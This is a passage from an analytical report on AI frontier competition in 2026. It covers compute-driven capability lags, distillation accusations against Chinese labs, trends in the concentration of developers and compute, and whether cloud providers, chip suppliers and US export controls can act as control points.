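The lasting lag depends on how much capability a tenfold compute advantage adds. On the scale used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, capability rises by 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × 2.30 = 0.39 points. The frontier was rising by 0.55 points a year, so a follower with equally good software and a tenth of the compute would stay about eight months behind. Estimates from individual Llama families range from six to ten months. This lag is shorter than the 15-month wait because the calculation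 assumes that the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's.

The performance effect keeps the lead intact under three conditions:

- The follower's compute does not grow faster than the leader's.
- The follower does not get better software than the leader.
- Extra capability is still possible and useful.

Pilz and colleagues expected leaders to extend their lead, because they were raising their spending faster than others and publishing less about their methods. Leaders that design their own chips may also pay less for compute. If a leader's compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has, and a follower's only doubles, the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's doubles every year. On the same scale, each doubling adds about two and a half months to the lag.

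The lead shrinks when there is a limit to how well a task can be done. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program would add little. Something similar has happened on some mathematics tests, where DeepSeek V4 Pro almost matched GPT-5.5. Open-ended work such as research or hacking has no obvious limit yet. Where AI systems compete directly, as in trading, even a small lead can be worth a lot.

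In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using compute figures and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression separated the contribution of compute from improvements shared by the whole field, advantages of particular companies, and differences between individual models. Greater compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Below the frontier, better methods mattered much more. Among major developers, the least compute needed to reach a fairly low score fell 50-fold over the period.

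The study covers one main test and mostly predates the reasoning models that followers copied quickly in 2025. It also found that models from the same company differ widely in efficiency. After adjusting for release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. A follower with a tenth of the compute can therefore occasionally match a leader's model by training an unusually efficient one, but doing so every time is much harder.

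The access effect matters even if the leader never loses its position. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, warns that training a dangerous model might eventually take so little compute that a developer could do it on a small, unmonitored cluster. One H100 running for three months at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about 160,000 times less than the largest publicly known training run. If compute requirements keep falling sixfold to tenfold a year, that gap would close in five to seven years. This is a long extrapolation, and very small models may never hold as much knowledge as large ones.

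### Three routes for developers with little compute

Better efficiency helps a follower close the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Ho, examines whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up for the shortfall through original innovation, copying ideas or distillation.

Original innovation is the only one of these that could take a follower past the frontier. Developers that are short of chips have a strong reason to look for ways to use less compute, and DeepSeek has found several. They can also take more risks, because a failed training run costs them less. But testing new ideas takes a lot of compute, and many of the best researchers work for the leaders. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.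 Google developed the Transformer, and OpenAI developed reasoning models. Ho therefore thinks original innovation favors the leaders, if anyone.

Followers can copy ideas quickly. In 2021, a small academic team took seven months, with few published details, to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The team's system used roughly half the training compute and scored 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

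Followers still have to train a new model to use a copied idea, and if the training run takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. Followers also need their own experiments to find out which details matter. Leaders can copy too, especially from companies that publish their models and methods. Ho doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold difference in compute, which seems right as long as the leader keeps coming up with new ideas.

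Distillation is more one-sided, because only the follower has a stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek showed how well it can work by using its reasoning model R1 to train smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table gives their scores on AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (a broader set of mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
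|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given GPQA score several-fold compared with ordinary training, and the compute needed to reach a given MATH score by a factor of hundreds or more. This difference is a reason not to rely on either test alone. The smallest model still solves 84% of the MATH problems, but its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

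Evidence on broader abilities points to smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training method, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models may be another example. They seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Users preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, but the mini models often do worse on tests that require a lot of knowledge.

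Ho concludes that distillation probably reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. Ho says this is a weak guess because the examples measure different things. Fewer tokens and fewer parameters do not translate directly into less compute. Distillation also cannot replace large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower has to build the practice tasks and pay for that training itself.

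Even a several-fold saving would shorten the wait considerably. If distillation saves fivefold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has a twofold gap left. At the sixfold yearly rate, closing it takes 4.6 months, compared with 15 months without distillation. The sixfold estimate excluded distilled models, so this calculation does not count the same saving twice. The result is close to the measured lags of the best Chinese and open-weight models, but that could be a coincidence.

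### Did Chinese companies train on American models?

American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation throughout 2026. Early in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic said Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax were distilling their models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April, Toner (2026), a researcher on US–China competition and former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee there was "strong evidence" of this.

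The most detailed government accusation came on September 8, in a joint advisory from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models in millions of interactions since late 2024. The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agencies also accused the companies of breaking the American developers' terms of use, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

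The Chinese government rejected the accusations the next day. The foreign ministry called them unfounded and credited China's progress to its own technological strength. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms.

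The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common, since OpenAI and others distill their own models, but the complaint is that Chinese companies used other developers' models without permission. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the American government wants to limit China's progress, so neither is neutral. Still, large-scale distillation probably took place, because Anthropic can see who uses its models and several accusers have reported similar activity.

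Distillation's effect on the Chinese models is much less certain. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic has attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese labs. It adds that the published figures do not measure how much distillation contributed to China's AI sector. The reported volumes are at least large enough to matter. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times the roughly 4 billion that DeepSeek used to distill R1. But it would be less than 1% of the 15.5 trillion tokens on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2, so the effect would be mainly on post-training.

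The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests K3's uneven abilities are a sign of distillation. K3 did well on general tests but averaged 32% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, compared with 76% for the leading American models. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would have taught K3 little about hacking. This is The Decoder's inference, and Moonshot may instead have put less work into hacking. A month later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, which suggests a developer can acquire such skills even when the leaders withhold the answers.

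Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, made the more specific accusation that Moonshot had used outputs of Claude Fable 5 to improve K3. K3 came out only 37 days after Fable 5, so any such outputs could have affected just the last stage of K3's training.

Other analysts give more credit to Chinese engineering. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group, who points to versions of attention that need less computation. Attention is the calculation by which a model relates each piece of text to the others, and the computation it needs rises steeply with the length of the text. Burke says that Chinese labs made the calculation about ten times simpler because American export controls left them short of chips. This helps a lot with long documents and long tasks, but it does not cut the cost of training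 a whole model tenfold, because attention is only part of the work.

Distillation and better engineering probably both help followers catch up. A company that lost access to American models would keep its engineering skill, but it could distill only from stronger models it could still use. Distillation can also make a follower look more efficient than it is, because estimates of its training compute leave out the compute the leader used to train the original model.

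### What happens if the leader stops or closes access?

A follower that relies on the leader's outputs would probably slow down if the leader closed access to its best models. On the scale used earlier, a fivefold saving in compute equals about six months of frontier progress. If the leader kept improving its models but sold none of them, a follower that lost the whole saving would gradually fall about six months further behind. For a threefold saving, the figure would be four months.

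If the leader stopped development but kept selling its current models, followers could keep learning from those models until they matched them. To go further, followers would have to rely on their own research, since they would have no stronger model to distill and no new ideas from the leader to copy. A shortage of compute would slow them most at this stage. A follower's past speed is therefore a reasonable guide to how soon it would match the leader, but it probably overstates how fast the follower would improve after that.

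This may make the frontier more concentrated than a ranking suggests. Six developers were within six months of the most capable model in August 2026, but two of them, Moonshot and Alibaba, are among the companies that the US agencies accused. If their position depends heavily on American models, fewer than six developers could keep advancing the frontier on their own. The available evidence does not show how much the two companies depend on those models.

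Closing access also has limited power to slow followers. They would keep the data they had already collected, and they could learn from one another. Anyone can use the published weights of Kimi K3 to produce training data, even if Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their own models. Followers could still distill models up to the level of the best open-weight release, which in 2026 was about four months behind the frontier on general tests.

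## Has frontier development become more or less concentrated since 2022?

Capability has spread to more developers since 2022, but computing power has probably become more concentrated. About ten developers were within a year of the most capable model in August 2026, up from three in mid-2024. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held the lead in that time. OpenAI and Anthropic have also increased their share of the world's AI chips.

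### Who led, and who was close?

The record starts in 2023 because the Epoch Capabilities Index data include no earlier models. GPT-4's year-long lead ended in February 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus.

The table counts developers on fixed dates, using scores Epoch AI had compiled by September 2026. A developer is within six months of the frontier if its best model scored at least as high as the world's best model of six months before. This measure is slightly stricter than the lag used earlier, which stays fixed after a model's release. For August 2026, it gives five developers within six months instead of six, and ten within a year instead of eleven.

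| End of | Leader | Others within six months | Total within six months | Total within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI | none | 1 | no data |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | OpenAI, Google | 3 | 3 |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Microsoft, xAI | 6 | 9 |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Google, Anthropic | 3 | 9 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | Google, Anthropic | 3 | 8 |
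| June 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | 2 | 10 |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI, Moonshot, Google, Alibaba | 5 | 10 |

The number of organizations within a year of the frontier tripled during 2024 and has hardly changed since. The number within six months has no clear trend, and small differences in score can change it a lot. Google missed the June 2026 cutoff by half a point, and xAI missed the August one by less than a tenth of a point. The high count for December 2024 is also misleading, because Microsoft and xAI barely passed the 130-point cutoff when OpenAI's new o1 model had already scored 143.

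The gap between the leader and the fifth-best developer has no clear trend either. It was 9 points at the end of 2023, 5 in June 2024, 12 at the end of 2024, 9 at the end of 2025 and 6 in August 2026.

Competition for first place has increased since 2023, but by less than the number of lead changes suggests. The Decoder counts 17 changes at the top since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, with a median time in first place of about seven weeks. Epoch AI's September data also show 17 changes, but in eight of them OpenAI replaced its own model. OpenAI led for about 80% of the time between March 2023 and the end of August 2026, Anthropic for 16% and Google for 3%.

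### Who entered, and who fell behind?

At the end of 2023, the six highest-scoring developers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, 01.AI, Google and Stability AI. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still in the top ten in August 2026. 01.AI, a Chinese company, has no scored model after March 2024, and Stability AI has none after July 2023. Mistral kept releasing models but fell further behind the leader, from 3.5 months in July 2024 to 16 months in April 2026.

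Inflection was the clearest case of a developer leaving the frontier. In 2023 it trained one of the first models to use more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, but Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024.

Newcomers and established companies took the vacant places:

- **DeepSeek** released R1 in January 2025, only 34 days after OpenAI's o1, the first model to score as high. That probably overstates how close DeepSeek was, because Epoch AI's own comparison never puts Chinese models less than four months behind.
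- **xAI** came within three months of the leader with Grok 4 in July 2025.
- **Moonshot** was 6.8 months behind with its first scored model in July 2025, and 4.4 months behind a year later.
- **Meituan** released a large model in 2026, but it has no ECI score, so its distance from the frontier is unknown.

Meta's record shows that a rich company can fall behind and then narrow the gap. Meta was one month behind the frontier with Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and almost seven months behind with Llama 4 in April 2025. It then had no new scored model for a year, and at the end of 2025 its best model scored 22 points below the leader's. Its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, was less than five months behind.

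Start-ups with very large funding have not yet reached the frontier. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025. Its first scored models, in July 2026, were nine months behind the frontier. Safe Superintelligence and Reflection AI also raised about $2 billion each in 2025, but neither has a model in Epoch AI's data. Safe Superintelligence has said it does not plan to sell products before it has built superintelligence, so its progress is hard to judge from the lack of a public model.

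### Have users spread out too?

The gap between the leading model and its competitors has narrowed more clearly in user votes than on the ECI. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studied ratings from Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the best model's lead over the tenth-best shrank by 53%, and its lead over the fiftieth-best shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. A model with a 100-point lead over another would win about 64% of the votes between them.

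Raman and colleagues also found that developers improved most where they were weakest. If a developer was 10 points further behind in one category, such as coding or creative writing, its next models gained about 4.8 points more there. In their mathematical model, all gaps eventually close if returns to investment diminish and followers keep making up a fixed fraction of each gap, but either condition may fail at the frontier. Votes may exaggerate the convergence, because most users cannot tell which of two good answers to a hard research question is better.

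The market for running models has also become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that OpenAI's share fell from 65% in early 2023 to 34% in early 2026, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% within 18 months. The concentration index fell from 4,558 to 2,086, so the effective number of developers rose from 2.2 to 4.8. The market is still highly concentrated under the current US threshold of 1,800. The paper calls it "moderately concentrated" because it uses the old threshold of 2,500.

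Raman and colleagues found that the effective number of developers on OpenRouter grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that the 100 largest developers had over 90% of open-model downloads before late 2022, and that concentration then fell steeply, especially in early 2024. Many of the new developers of open models were individuals and small groups adapting existing models, so we can infer little from this fall about who can train a frontier model.

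*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that concentration is rising even as more organizations join. It counts business relationships instead of sales. The top 10% of organizations now hold a larger share of relationships, but the effective number of organizations has also risen, which means the concentration index has fallen. Both changes can happen when many small companies enter, so this is weak evidence of consolidation.

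### Has compute become more concentrated?

The number of developers above a fixed threshold has grown quickly. Based on the release dates of the models on Epoch AI's list, three developers had passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023, eleven by the end of 2024 and twelve by mid-2025. The count still includes Inflection.

The number of developers within a factor of ten of the largest known training run rose and then fell. At the end of 2024, all eleven developers were within that range of the largest, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Two months later xAI released Grok-3, which used nine times as much compute as Gemini, so by mid-2025 the count was down to five.

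Shares of the world's AI chips are a better guide to who has the compute for frontier research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's stock grew roughly fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Anthropic's grew even faster that year, from 209,000 to 1.19 million. The two companies' combined share of all AI compute sold so far rose from about 9% to 15% during 2025.

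That increase is uncertain. Epoch AI's alternative estimate of OpenAI's compute, based on the company's cloud spending, is 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million a year later. By that estimate, OpenAI's compute grew 3.2-fold, barely faster than the world's. Epoch AI trusts the electrical power figures for OpenAI more, because the company disclosed them itself. Anthropic's growth is uncertain too, because the 2024 estimate relies on spending and the 2025 estimate on power. Its cloud spending rose only 2.7-fold in 2025. The two companies' share therefore probably rose, but perhaps by much less than the main estimates imply.

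Ownership of AI compute has also become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63% of the world's total in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

### Could two developers take most of the world's compute?

The projection described earlier, which Epoch AI's Josh You published in May 2026, assumes that two developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. You put the actual share of OpenAI and Anthropic at 15–20% of operating compute at the end of 2025. After t years,

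share = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share reaches 84% after five years, but that figure depends heavily on the growth rate, as the table shows for a world total that triples every year.

| Yearly growth of the two developers | Years to reach 40% | Years to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| about 3.3-fold | 6–7 | 12–15 |
| 4-fold (You's illustration) | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4.9-fold (the main estimates for 2025) | 1.4 | 2.8 |

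The slowest case is close to OpenAI's own plans. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year. Its computing capacity grew about a third faster than its power capacity because newer chips were more efficient. If that continues, its computing capacity would grow about 3.3-fold a year.

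Such growth has to slow once little of other people's compute is left to take over. If the five largest developers each grew fourfold a year from their combined 38%, they would reach that point in less than three and a half years. Chip production would be hard to speed up, because spending on AI hardware and data centers already takes up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. You thinks progress would slow but not stop, since even constant spending would keep adding chips.

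Other developers could still have a lot of compute even if two held a large share. In You's five-year case, the world total grows 243-fold, so the remaining 16% would be about 38 times the whole world's compute at the end of 2025. That would be enough for a great many training runs of today's size. The top two could be far ahead while many more organizations became able to build what is now a frontier model.

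### Mergers and dependence

SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). xAI had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). The merger did not reduce the number of independent decision makers, because Musk already controlled both companies.

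SpaceX's rental of data centers to Anthropic and Google could change that number more. Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) explains that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other sites because of network delays and mismatched chips. Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026) reports that xAI had also lost eight co-founders and that its pretraining team had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five within a year. xAI's models slipped from about three months behind the leader in February 2026 to more than six months behind in the summer.

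Renting out chips has meanwhile become lucrative. SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Anthropic's rent of $1.25 billion a month would account for about half of that. By November SpaceX was earning more than half its money from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, and Musk had warned that this might be more profitable than developing new AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). SpaceX also discussed a lease with Microsoft over the summer (The Information, *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*).

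SpaceX is still competing, since it continues to release models and has a very large data center of its own. If it gave up frontier development, there would be one fewer developer, and its chips would probably go to the remaining leaders. Musk has called the Anthropic deal short-term and said SpaceX might take the capacity back, but Google's lease runs until June 2029.

OpenAI once relied mainly on Microsoft for computing power, but it signed computing deals with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, so no single cloud company can now cut off all of its compute.

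### How far ahead can each trend be trusted?

| Measure | Change | Direction | Useful for predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers within six months | between 1 and 6, no clear trend | unclear | a few months |
| Developers within a year | 3 in June 2024, 10 in August 2026 | less concentrated | about a year |
| Developers above 10^25 FLOP | 3 in 2023, 12 in mid-2025 | less concentrated | the spread of older capabilities |
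| Market for running models | effective number 2.2 in 2023, 4.8 in 2026 | less concentrated | about a year |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's share of chips sold | 9% in 2024, 15% in 2025 | more concentrated | one to two years |
| Hyperscalers' share of compute owned | 63% in early 2024, 71% in late 2025 | more concentrated | one to two years |

The horizons are judgements based on how quickly each measure can change. A single release can move a developer in or out of the six-month group, whereas Mistral and Meta took most of a year or longer to fall far behind. Customers can switch models within days, so market shares are a poor basis for longer forecasts. Compute shares change more slowly because a large data center takes about two years to build and developers sign contracts years ahead. But the trend in OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share is based on two year-end estimates, far too few to support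 a five-year forecast.

In 2027, there will therefore most likely be two or three developers at the top and about ten within a year of them. Consolidation is more likely after that, if the leaders keep increasing their share of compute and followers cannot compensate with better methods.

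## Are cloud providers and chip suppliers fewer and better control points than developers?

There are fewer chip suppliers than frontier developers, but not fewer cloud providers. TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest features. Suppliers can limit how much computing power a developer gets, but they can hardly judge how safely the developer uses it. Controls on the layers with the fewest companies would also take the longest to have an effect. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, and Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI compute, yet their best models are only months behind the frontier.

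### How concentrated is each layer?

Akimitsu applies the same concentration index to most layers of the supply chain, and it rises steeply towards the factories.

| Layer | Leading companies | Concentration index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | three largest, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | three largest, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, about 65% of compute sold | at least 4,600 | at most 2.2 |
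| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, 100% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Akimitsu gives no index for AI chip design, so that row combines two estimates from Epoch AI. Nvidia's chips provide about 65% of the AI compute sold so far, a share that has fallen as Google and Amazon build more of their own chips. Google's TPUs provide nearly a fifth, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Squaring those two shares and adding the results gives about 4,600. Akimitsu cites 86% for the leading chip company, but that figure probably leaves out most of the chips that cloud companies design for themselves.

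Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies memory and packaging, not processors, as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. Because neither has slack, a cut in the supply of either would soon reduce the number of finished chips.

Akimitsu's index for cloud services is based on revenue from all kinds of cloud computing, so ownership of AI chips is a better measure. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Another Epoch AI post puts their share at about two-thirds, but 71% is the better figure because the lower one probably predates a correction. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that until April 15 the data counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which inflated the world total by about a million H100e. If the five companies had 14.2 million H100e, their share would be 71% with a world total of 20 million but 68%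 with 21 million.

Google owned about 25% of the total. If the other four hyperscalers split their 46% equally, the index for ownership of AI compute would be about 1,150. An unequal split would raise it, so the effective number of owners is at most about nine. There are as many hyperscalers as large American developers, but the hyperscalers control a much larger share of the world's compute.

The remaining 29% is about 5.8 million H100e. Chinese companies own about a million of those, and the rest belongs to SpaceX, smaller cloud companies, other businesses and research laboratories. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that there are at least dozens of smaller AI clouds, and that the largest, CoreWeave, probably had more compute than xAI at the end of 2025. If a rule covered only the five hyperscalers, a developer trying to avoid it could use many other providers.

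### What could a supplier do?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the best-known argument for controlling AI through compute. According to Akimitsu's summary, the paper argues that compute is uniquely governable because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and made by a very concentrated supply chain.

Compute is detectable because satellite images can reveal a large data center. It is excludable because a supplier can refuse chips to one buyer and sell them to another, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public. It is quantifiable because the number of chips, their speed and the time available set an upper limit on the amount of training. Its supply chain is also concentrated, so only a few companies have to cooperate.

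A supplier can refuse to sell, check who its customers are, report large training runs to a government, or cut off service. One proposal would make cloud providers responsible for the last three, much as banks must check their customers and report suspicious payments.

Cloud providers charge by the chip and by the hour, so they already know how much computing each customer rents. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second at its peak, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, takes at least 14 million H100-hours. A customer that has rented fewer hours than that cannot have crossed the threshold on rented chips. At $1.50 an hour, that much time costs $21 million, so a provider would have to look closely at very few customers.

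This check works well for newcomers but badly for the leaders. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, which can supply 14 million H100-hours in eight hours. Its cloud providers cannot tell from its bill whether it used a month of computing for one huge training run, thousands of small experiments or serving users. They would have to examine individual jobs, for example by measuring how many chips exchange data with one another, or trust OpenAI's own reports. Customers can also split their work among several providers, so that each provider sees only part of it unless the providers share records.

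Cloud providers and chip suppliers are better at enforcing a decision that somebody else has made, such as a limit on training, than at deciding what is safe. Even a perfect record of compute would show only how much training a developer had done, not whether the model deceives people or helps them attack a power station, or whether the developer tested for either. A cloud provider could require test results as a condition of service, but somebody would still have to judge them, and the developer knows far more about the model than the provider does.

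Suppliers in the most concentrated layers get their power from refusing supply, because raising prices would achieve little. Akimitsu explains that a rise in an input's price affects a product's price in proportion to the input's share of the product's cost. If a material makes up 1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price makes the chip about 1% more expensive, but withholding the material can stop production altogether.

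### Which developers could each supplier stop?

| Developer | Main outside clouds | Main chip designers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Nvidia |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, SpaceX | Amazon, Google, Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | none | Google |
| Meta | some rented capacity, but mostly its own | Nvidia, AMD |
| SpaceXAI | little rented capacity | Nvidia |

Of the five developers, outside cloud providers could shut down only OpenAI and Anthropic, which together used about half of the group's compute at the end of 2025. Several providers would have to act together, because each company now rents from more than one. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, according to Epoch AI. A developer that owns its chips is harder for a cloud provider to shut down.

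The manufacturers are the only suppliers that all five developers share. TSMC, the memory makers and ASML could halt the growth of every American developer, but this would also hold back hospitals, universities and everyone else who needs AI chips. TSMC makes a processor long before it is installed in a data center, so it knows much less about the final user than a cloud provider does and cannot easily tell whether that user will be a careful developer or a reckless one.

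Google would be hard to control through its suppliers and is poorly placed to control other developers. It develops frontier models, designs its own chips and rents chips to Anthropic, one of its main rivals. If Google cut off Anthropic and cited safety, outsiders could not easily tell whether it was trying to get rid of a competitor. Google and Amazon have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so all three would lose rental income and reduce the value of their investments by cutting off these customers.

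Nvidia also depends on a few large customers. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, and the five hyperscalers together for over 55%. If Nvidia refused to supply Microsoft, it would lose about a fifth of the revenue from its main business. None of these companies is likely to act against a large customer without a government order.

The authority to shut down a data center may not belong to one company. Epoch AI assigns each chip to the company that controls it in practice, but property developers and outside investors own part of some sites, including some of xAI's.

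### What have US export controls achieved?

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so China is the closest thing to a natural experiment in controlling AI through compute. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a license for advanced chips even at sites in other countries, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

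The policy has been inconsistent. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing license applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that, among other conditions, the computing power of the exported chips could not exceed half of what American customers had received. Exporters also had to list remote users in certain countries. Ten months later, the government tightened the rules again.

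The controls have coincided with a large gap in hardware but no clear increase in the lag between models. China's share of the world's AI compute has fallen, not counting smuggled or rented chips. But by most measures, Chinese models in the summer of 2026 were no further behind than their average lag since 2023, which is seven months. Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited chips, so the controls may have prevented them from catching up completely. But the controls clearly did not prevent Chinese developers from staying within a year of the frontier.

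Renting chips was one way around the controls. The New York Times found that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The US government moved against this practice on November 19, 2026, with a new rule set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

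The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to any overseas data center that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. BIS will consider license applications individually. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks.

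Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Training a model of Kimi K3's size in three months takes four to eight times as many. A company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its work among data centers that are linked to work as one.

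The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If a data center starts to serve a Chinese company above the threshold, its operator needs a license. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The government now requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as well, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

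Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half its usual pace and fall another six months behind within a year, increasing its lag from the 4.4 months measured in August to more than ten. The real effect would probably be smaller, because a model that takes a year to develop should improve more than one that takes six months, and because some overseas data centers may get licenses.

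Z.ai's delays are harder to interpret. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source attributed the delay partly to American developers' better protection against distillation, and thought the new rule could push the release into 2027. The rule cannot explain much of the missed November date, because it took effect only on the 19th. Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it perform as well as models with two to three trillion. If so, it is a good example of a developer making up for scarce chips.

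### Where does control over compute leak?

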